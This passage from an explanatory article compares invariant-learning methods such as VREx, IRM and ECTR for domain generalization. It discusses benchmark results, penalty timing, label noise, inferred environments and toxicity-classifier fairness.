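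Risk distribution matching averaged 64.8% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 61.9% for VREx. Most of its lead over VREx comes from DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six environments. On that dataset, risk distribution matching reached 43.4% and VREx 33.6%. Without DomainNet, their averages are 70.1% and 69.0%. CORAL, which matches the means and variances of the network's internal features, averaged 64.6% on all five datasets, almost as high as risk distribution matching.

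Estimating a distribution takes more data than estimating a mean. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 25,000 images on Coloured MNIST and found that larger batches improved accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their method did less well on OfficeHome, which has only about 240 images per class, and they suggest it overfitted the loss distributions there.

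### Stricter matching with unequal noise

Matching more of the loss distribution excludes more accidental equalities, but it also excludes invariant predictors whose errors have a different spread in each environment. In the system with two effects, suppose vY rises from 1 to 2 along with v2. The predictor that uses X1 alone now has unequal risks, so both VREx and distribution matching reject it. Other predictors still satisfy VREx, such as equal weights on X1 and X3, which give a risk of 0.75 in both environments. But no linear predictor has equal loss distributions. That would require zero weight on X3, and the remaining noise from Y and X2 doubles between the environments.

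A finite penalty still yields a model in this case, but the model trades accuracy against a mismatch it cannot remove, and it need not rely on X1. Subtracting a noise estimate from the mean risk would not be enough either, because that shifts the loss distribution without changing its spread. If the environments differ only in their mix of easy and hard examples, reweighting by the invariant features could align the whole distributions by equalizing the mixes. It could not do so if the same input has noisier labels in one environment. Coloured MNIST does not reveal this problem, because shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in every environment.

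## Training behaviour and experimental results

The results so far mostly describe the best predictor under each objective. A deep network learns features gradually and may never reach that predictor, so a penalty's effect depends on what the network has learned by the time the penalty becomes strong.

### When to raise the penalty

If a strong penalty is applied before a network can recognise shapes, it pushes the network towards giving the same output for every image, which Krueger and colleagues report impedes further learning. Once the network has memorised the training labels, its risks in both training environments are close to zero, regardless of which features it uses to classify new images. When Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Coloured MNIST with ERM alone for long enough, the VREx and IRMv1 penalties both fell almost to zero, even though neither was being minimised.

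The VREx penalty shrinks faster than the risks do. Suppose memorisation reduces the risks in two environments from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.001 and 0.002. This makes the risks 100 times smaller and their variance 10,000 times smaller. At β = 10,000, the weights on the two environments' gradients change from −499 and 501 to −4 and 6, and the gradients also shrink.

Krueger and colleagues use a step schedule that starts with a low penalty weight, then raises it sharply after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and cuts the learning rate in proportion. An exponential schedule did much worse, though its accuracy was still above 50%.

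They tried the step at different epochs and compared the results with accuracy on a validation set in which colour matches the label 85% of the time, as it does on average in training. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% on such data, so a higher training accuracy means that the network has memorised labels. Test accuracy was best when the step came just as the gap between training and validation accuracy began to grow. Waiting that long helps because the network is still learning shapes after the first few epochs. Its accuracy on images without colour was still rising even when it seemed to have settled on colour, with 85% accuracy in training and 15% in the test environment.

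This rule needs data only from the training environments, but Krueger and colleagues found it by looking at these same Coloured MNIST runs, and they say it needs testing on another task.

The IRMv1 penalty on a single example helps explain why timing matters so much. Qiao and Low derive its gradient for the logistic loss. If the correct label is 1 and the network gives it log-odds φ and probability p, the penalty is proportional to

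φ²·(1 − p)²

This is zero when p is 50%, rises to a peak at about 78%, and falls back to zero as p approaches 100%. A strong penalty therefore keeps an uncertain prediction from becoming confident. Qiao and Low find that, with λ above about 100, the loss on one example oscillates instead of settling near zero. The same formula implies that the penalty pushes a prediction already past the peak towards full confidence, so it cannot undo memorisation that has gone that far. (IRMv1 averages the slopes within an environment before squaring, so the formula is exact only for an environment with one example.)

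A small penalty is also poor evidence of invariance. In Yoshida and Slavakis's Coloured MNIST runs, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero over the last 50 epochs. Their two extrapolated versions of IRMv1 kept larger penalties but had higher test accuracy.

### Coloured MNIST with and without covariate shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives these accuracies on the original Coloured MNIST.

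| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| VREx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Model without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

VREx, IRM and MM-REx all come within seven points of the model without colour. The differences between them are about as large as the reported uncertainty of up to 2.5 points, so the table does not establish a ranking. Group DRO fails because predicting from colour gives a lower risk than predicting from digit shape in both training environments.

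According to the caption, some of the results come from tuning on the test set. VREx and MM-REx reuse the hyperparameters from Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM experiment and change only the penalty, so they inherit any tuning done for that experiment.

Krueger and colleagues expected VREx to gain an advantage when the mix of inputs also changes, and built three variants to test this:

- Class imbalance changes the share of the digits 0 to 4.
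- Digit imbalance leaves out 0 and 5 and changes the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7.
- Colour imbalance uses two versions of red and two of green, and changes how often each version appears.

In each variant, a number p between 0 and 0.5 sets how much the training environments overlap. At p = 0, they share no kinds of input. Colour's reliability still differs between the environments, so each variant combines covariate shift with a shifting feature.

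With the original hyperparameters, VREx outperformed IRM in all three variants. To rule out poor settings for IRM, the team then tried 340 random combinations for each value of p, varying the network's width, the learning rate, the length of training, and the strength and timing of the penalty. At p = 0.1, VREx exceeded 50% test accuracy in 4.4% of the trials with class imbalance and 23.7% of those with digit imbalance. At p = 0.2 with colour imbalance, it did so in 2.0% of trials. IRM did not exceed 50% in any trial in these three cases.

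Most settings failed even for VREx. A success rate of 2.0% is about seven trials out of 340, and 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip. At high values of p, IRM succeeded more often than VREx, because VREx more often had higher accuracy in the test environment than in training. This usually means the network has learned a useless rule such as "the opposite of the colour".

### Simulated robots and company accounts

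The same paper tests the penalties in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. The agent observes a noisy version of the robot's state, plus noise-free copies of one or two state variables multiplied by a factor η, which is 1 or 2 in the training environments and 3 in the test environment. Part of the agent's network also learns to predict the next three rewards.

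The scaled copy is an attractive predictor because it has no noise, but the correct weight on it depends on η. If the reward rises by 1 with each unit of the original variable, the correct weight is 1 in the first training environment and 1/2 in the second. Least squares fitted to both environments gives a weight of 0.6, which overstates the variable's effect by 80% when η = 3.

VREx outperformed IRM and ERM on two tasks, averaged over ten runs, with hyperparameters chosen on a third. Random rewards can make some environments noisier than others, and VREx failed under that condition in the linear experiments. Krueger and colleagues conclude that its robustness to covariate shift mattered more on these tasks than its sensitivity to unequal noise.

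Neither IRM nor VREx clearly outperformed ERM on a financial dataset. The task was to predict from 37 published indicators whether a company's value would rise the following year, with each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Across all 20 ways of choosing three years for training, one for validation and one for testing, average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for VREx, with error bars of about five points. On individual splits, IRM and VREx differed substantially from ERM but little from each other.

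### Choosing a model without test data

Someone who trains a model for an unseen environment cannot use that environment to choose the penalty weight. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) supports more than one approach to selecting hyperparameters, the most common of which uses held-out data from the training environments. Krueger and colleagues used this approach and found almost no difference between the methods.

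| Method | Coloured MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| VREx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

Part of the drop on Coloured MNIST comes from DomainBed's scoring, which holds out each environment in turn and averages the three results. When the reversed environment is in the training data, colour predicts the wrong label about half the time in the pooled data, so even ERM uses shape. ERM should therefore score about 75% on each of the two original training environments and 10% on the reversed one, an average of 53%, whereas a model that always used shape would average 75%. One would thus expect a score of 52% from a model that fails completely on the reversed environment and works on the others.

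The selection rule explains why VREx and IRM fail there too. On validation images from the original training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. A run in which the penalty has stopped the model from using colour therefore scores lower than a run in which the penalty was too weak or came too late. Holding out a whole training environment for validation would not help, because a model trained on B alone and tested on A would still score 90% by using colour.

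With validation images from the test environment, the penalties regain their advantage, as they did in Wong and colleagues' experiments on Coloured MNIST.

An earlier experiment in Krueger and colleagues' appendix suggests how much choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy can inflate a method's results. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, with hyperparameters chosen this way, VREx beat ERM by 1.7 points. With the same settings on PACS, the lead was 0.5 points.

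For photographs, however, model selection does not explain the lack of a clear benefit. Even with validation data from the test environment, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists VREx at 78.1% on VLCS and 87.2% on PACS, only half a percentage point above ERM on each. IRM is below ERM on both.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

These comparisons date from 2020 and 2021, but later results are mostly similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports an average accuracy of 61.6% for IRM on the five DomainBed datasets, just below VREx and further behind ERM. Most of ERM's lead comes from DomainNet, where it reaches 40.9% while IRM and VREx both score below 34%. Without DomainNet, the averages are 68.9% for ERM, 69.0% for VREx and 68.5% for IRM.

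*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes most of its baseline results from earlier papers. Its PACS and VLCS averages for ERM, IRM and VREx are identical to those in the 2025 table, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still bases its benchmark on the finding that well-tuned ERM matches or beats the specialised methods. IRM, VREx and group DRO remain standard baselines, for example in *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognising emotional states from phones and wearable devices.

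Yoshida and Slavakis found in new experiments that the benefit depends on the kind of shift. They trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on two datasets with a planted colour correlation and two in which the style or source of the images changes.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
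| IRMv1 with variance extrapolation | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with minimax extrapolation | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

IRMv1 more than doubles ERM's accuracy when colour is the shifting feature, but makes little difference on PACS and VLCS. The minimax version beat the variance version in a small linear model and in a three-layer network on Coloured MNIST. It did worse on average in a larger network, where the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly between training steps. Krueger and colleagues preferred VREx to MM-REx because of this instability.

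*Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) ranks VREx above the other methods it tested on PACS and OfficeHome because VREx's accuracy falls least between validation and test data. This is weak evidence, since a model that does badly on both can also have a small fall. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches for the worst environment consistent with the training data and a given causal graph, instead of testing on one fixed environment. IRM did much worse in these worst-case environments than earlier papers had reported.

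Large pretrained models leave less room for any method to improve on ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) classified PACS images with features from CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of networks trained on very large image collections. Giving the classifier information about each picture's style usually helped, but only marginally for the largest models. One configuration averaged 98.6% accuracy, compared with about 85% in the older tables. The experiment did not test the VREx or IRM penalties, so it shows only that little error remains on PACS for a penalty to remove.

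### Label noise

Qiao and Low (2024) asked whether label noise could explain when these methods beat ERM. A quarter of the labels in Coloured MNIST are wrong by design. Without that noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could not lower its training error by relying on colour instead.

The theory covers a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples. The classifier can use invariant features, shifting features, and many irrelevant features that let it memorise individual examples. Many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights, which discourages memorising more examples.

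Let n be the number of examples, γ the share in which the shifting feature matches the clean label, and η the share of flipped labels. A classifier that uses the invariant features has to memorise only the flipped labels, a share η. One that uses the shifting feature has to memorise the examples where that feature contradicts the noisy label, a share γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η). The difference between the two counts is

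n·(1 − γ)·(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, a classifier using the shifting feature must memorise 10 more examples than one using the invariant features when there is no noise, but only 5 more when η = 0.25. Qiao and Low prove that the classifier using the shifting feature has the smaller total weights, with high probability, if the invariant features need sufficiently larger weights. The required margin is the number of extra memorised examples times the average weight needed to memorise one. Noise lowers this margin, which favours the shifting feature, while more data raises it.

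IRMv1 resists memorisation because its penalty discourages confident predictions on individual examples. VREx has a similar effect, since a large β raises the loss in an environment whose risk falls well below the mean. On Coloured MNIST, both methods outperformed ERM by a growing margin as Qiao and Low added noise. After 20,000 training steps with 25% noise, ERM and group DRO had memorised the wrong labels, but IRMv1 and VREx largely had not. Complete memorisation would also have satisfied both penalties, so the benefit came from the training dynamics.

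The same benefit did not appear on real images. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and selected models using data from the test distribution. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background is the shifting feature. In CelebA, the task is to classify people as blond or not, which correlates with gender. In the versions marked "+", the methods are given only which of two environments each image came from. In the others, each combination of label and shifting feature is its own environment. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, first without added noise and then with 10% of the training labels flipped.

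| Method | Waterbirds+ | Waterbirds | CelebA+ | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 / 64.6 | 86.7 / 61.4 | 71.7 / 65.4 | 88.1 / 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 / 65.6 | 84.9 / 61.9 | 71.9 / 61.7 | 87.6 / 63.0 |
| IRM | 78.5 / 63.3 | 87.0 / 58.8 | 75.4 / 62.4 | 88.0 / 59.3 |
| VREx | 78.3 / 66.6 | 87.4 / 59.2 | 73.9 / 69.9 | 89.3 / 60.2 |

No method is best on every dataset. With noisy labels, VREx is 4.5 points ahead of ERM on CelebA+ but 2.9 points behind on CelebA. On PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and a set of wildlife-camera images, IRM and VREx rarely matched ERM, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels, did best. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) lists ERM accuracies with 25% noise of 74.5% on PACS, 71.9% on VLCS and 54.9% on OfficeHome, compared with 73.5%, 71.8% and 53.0% for VREx.

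Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise. The shifting feature may also be harder to learn than the right one; for example, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. The training environments may also be too similar. In Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, the reliability of the shifting feature differs by less than two percentage points between environments, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST. A two-point gap in error gives a variance of 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for the colour rule in Coloured MNIST.

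Their results may also understate how well the methods can perform. They tried only 20 hyperparameter settings per method, and their group DRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are well below those in the original work.

### Weighting hard examples within each environment

An environment's average loss can hide a small set of examples that contradict the shifting feature. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, give such examples more weight and apply an IRM-type penalty to the reweighted data. Their method, ECTR, trains a second network that assigns a score to each input. The scores become weights that sum to one within each environment, so no environment can gain influence at another's expense. The objective is the average over environments of

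weighted risk + λ·|slope of the weighted risk| − κ·KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the weights are from equal (or, with inferred environments, from each example's share of membership). The main network minimises this objective while the second network maximises it.

If only the losses mattered, the best weights for the second network would be proportional to exp(loss/κ). At κ = 1, an example with a loss of 2 would count about six times as much as one with a loss of 0.2. CVaR applied to examples instead weights every example in the highest-loss fraction equally and gives the rest no weight.

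The second network also favours examples that make the slope larger, which could help with a known weakness of IRMv1. The unwanted predictor described earlier, which still uses colour, has a slope of zero only because its overconfidence on inputs where shape and colour agree cancels its underconfidence on inputs where they disagree. Weighting the two kinds of input equally would change the slope to about −0.009.

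In a synthetic test, the shifting feature matches the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in training but 20% and 0.1% in testing, where the features are also noisier. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4% for ECTR, 63.0% without the KL term, and 60.5% for a version that uses the weights for prediction but not for the slope. In easier settings, the gain from using the same weights for both prediction and the slope shrank to 5.5 and 3.2 points.

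A second round of experiments compared ECTR with other methods over five runs.

| Task | VREx | Risk distribution matching | ECTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 0.557 | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| CelebA, accuracy | 70.8% | 69.8% | 77.6% |
| CelebA, worst environment | 60.1% | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| Synthetic test, accuracy | 42.4% | 42.4% | 44.7% |

The CelebA task here is to detect smiling in data where smiling correlates with gender. The gains on CelebA and house prices are large. On the hardest synthetic setting, ECTR beat VREx in all five runs, but its accuracy averaged below 50% and varied by about 22 points between runs, so none of the methods handled that shift reliably.

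ECTR improves much less on its closest predecessor, which has the same kind of penalty without the weights. Worst-case accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.6% on CelebA and from 81.1% to 81.3% on Adult, and both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On house prices, ECTR took about a third longer to train than an unweighted version. When the second network learned quickly and the KL term was weak, nearly all the weight collapsed onto a few examples in every run.

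Weighting examples by loss is risky when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples have high losses. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the CelebA training labels, CVaR within environments gave the mislabelled examples about twice their proportional weight, while ECTR weighted them almost exactly in proportion. This is probably because ECTR's second network receives the inputs but not the labels. Worst-environment accuracy was 51.5% with ECTR, 50.3% with equal weights and 46.2% with CVaR.

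### When nobody has labelled the environments

All of these penalties compare environments, but many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. In 2021, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the data. It starts with a model trained with ERM, searches for the split of the data that makes this model violate the IRM condition most, and then trains an invariant model on the resulting environments.

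Inferring environments this way can work very well on Coloured MNIST. The best colour predictor for the pooled data has outputs of ±0.7. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of its loss over the whole pool is zero. Splitting the pool in two to maximise the sum of squared slopes separates the images whose colour matches the label, where the slope is −0.21, from those whose colour does not, where it is 1.19. Colour is then always right in one inferred environment and always wrong in the other, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in both.

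The method depends on the first model learning the shifting feature. If it learned shape instead, the same search would split the images by whether shape predicted the label correctly, and the invariant model would ignore shape.

An algorithm trained only on pooled data cannot determine which feature's error rate varies across environments. Suppose colour is wrong in 15% of the pooled images and shape in 25%, independently of each other. Colour's error rate may be 10% in one hidden environment and 20% in the other, while shape's stays at 25%. Or colour's may stay at 15% while shape's is 20% in one environment and 30% in the other. Both cases produce exactly the same pooled data.

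Later methods therefore often use an extra variable that carries information about the environments. ECTR's version for unlabelled data uses such a variable to assign each example a share in every environment, and adjusts the shares to increase the slope penalty. For house prices, the variable is the year of construction. Wang and colleagues compared this version with EIIL and two successors, ZIN (2022) and TIVA (2023). The table gives the result in the worst test environment or group. Lower is better for house prices.

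| Method | House prices, squared error | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.642 | 47.1% | 78.5% |
| EIIL | 0.931 | 49.5% | 69.9% |
| ZIN | 0.518 | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| TIVA | 0.466 | 59.4% | 78.3% |
| ECTR, inferred environments | 0.457 | 71.2% | 81.2% |
| ECTR, known environments | 0.546 | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| IRM, known environments | 0.657 | 72.2% | 78.8% |

EIIL did considerably worse than ERM on house prices and Adult, so inferring environments can hurt performance. On house prices, ECTR did better with inferred environments than with known ones. The known environments group houses only by decade of construction, and the exact year gives more detail.

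To test whether the environments mattered, Wang and colleagues also gave ECTR fixed environment assignments and then shuffled them. Shuffling raised its average squared error on house prices from 0.415 to 0.527. On the Adult dataset, accuracy was 84.3% with the correct assignments and 84.4% with shuffled ones, so ECTR's advantage there cannot come from knowing the environments.

### Toxic comments and group fairness

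Invariance penalties can also make a classifier fairer if the shifting feature is a mention of a social group. When comments that mention a group are unusually often toxic in the training data, a model can treat the mention as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments about that group. A model that ignores the mention makes fewer of these errors.

Adragna, Creager, Madras and Zemel tested this idea in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020). They trained toxicity classifiers on biased sets of internet comments and tested them on unbiased data. IRM was more accurate and fairer than ERM on the test data, although they also describe difficulties in applying IRM. Fairness improved because the test data no longer contained the bias. On data with the same bias as the training set, a model that drops the mention would ignore a feature that still predicts the label.
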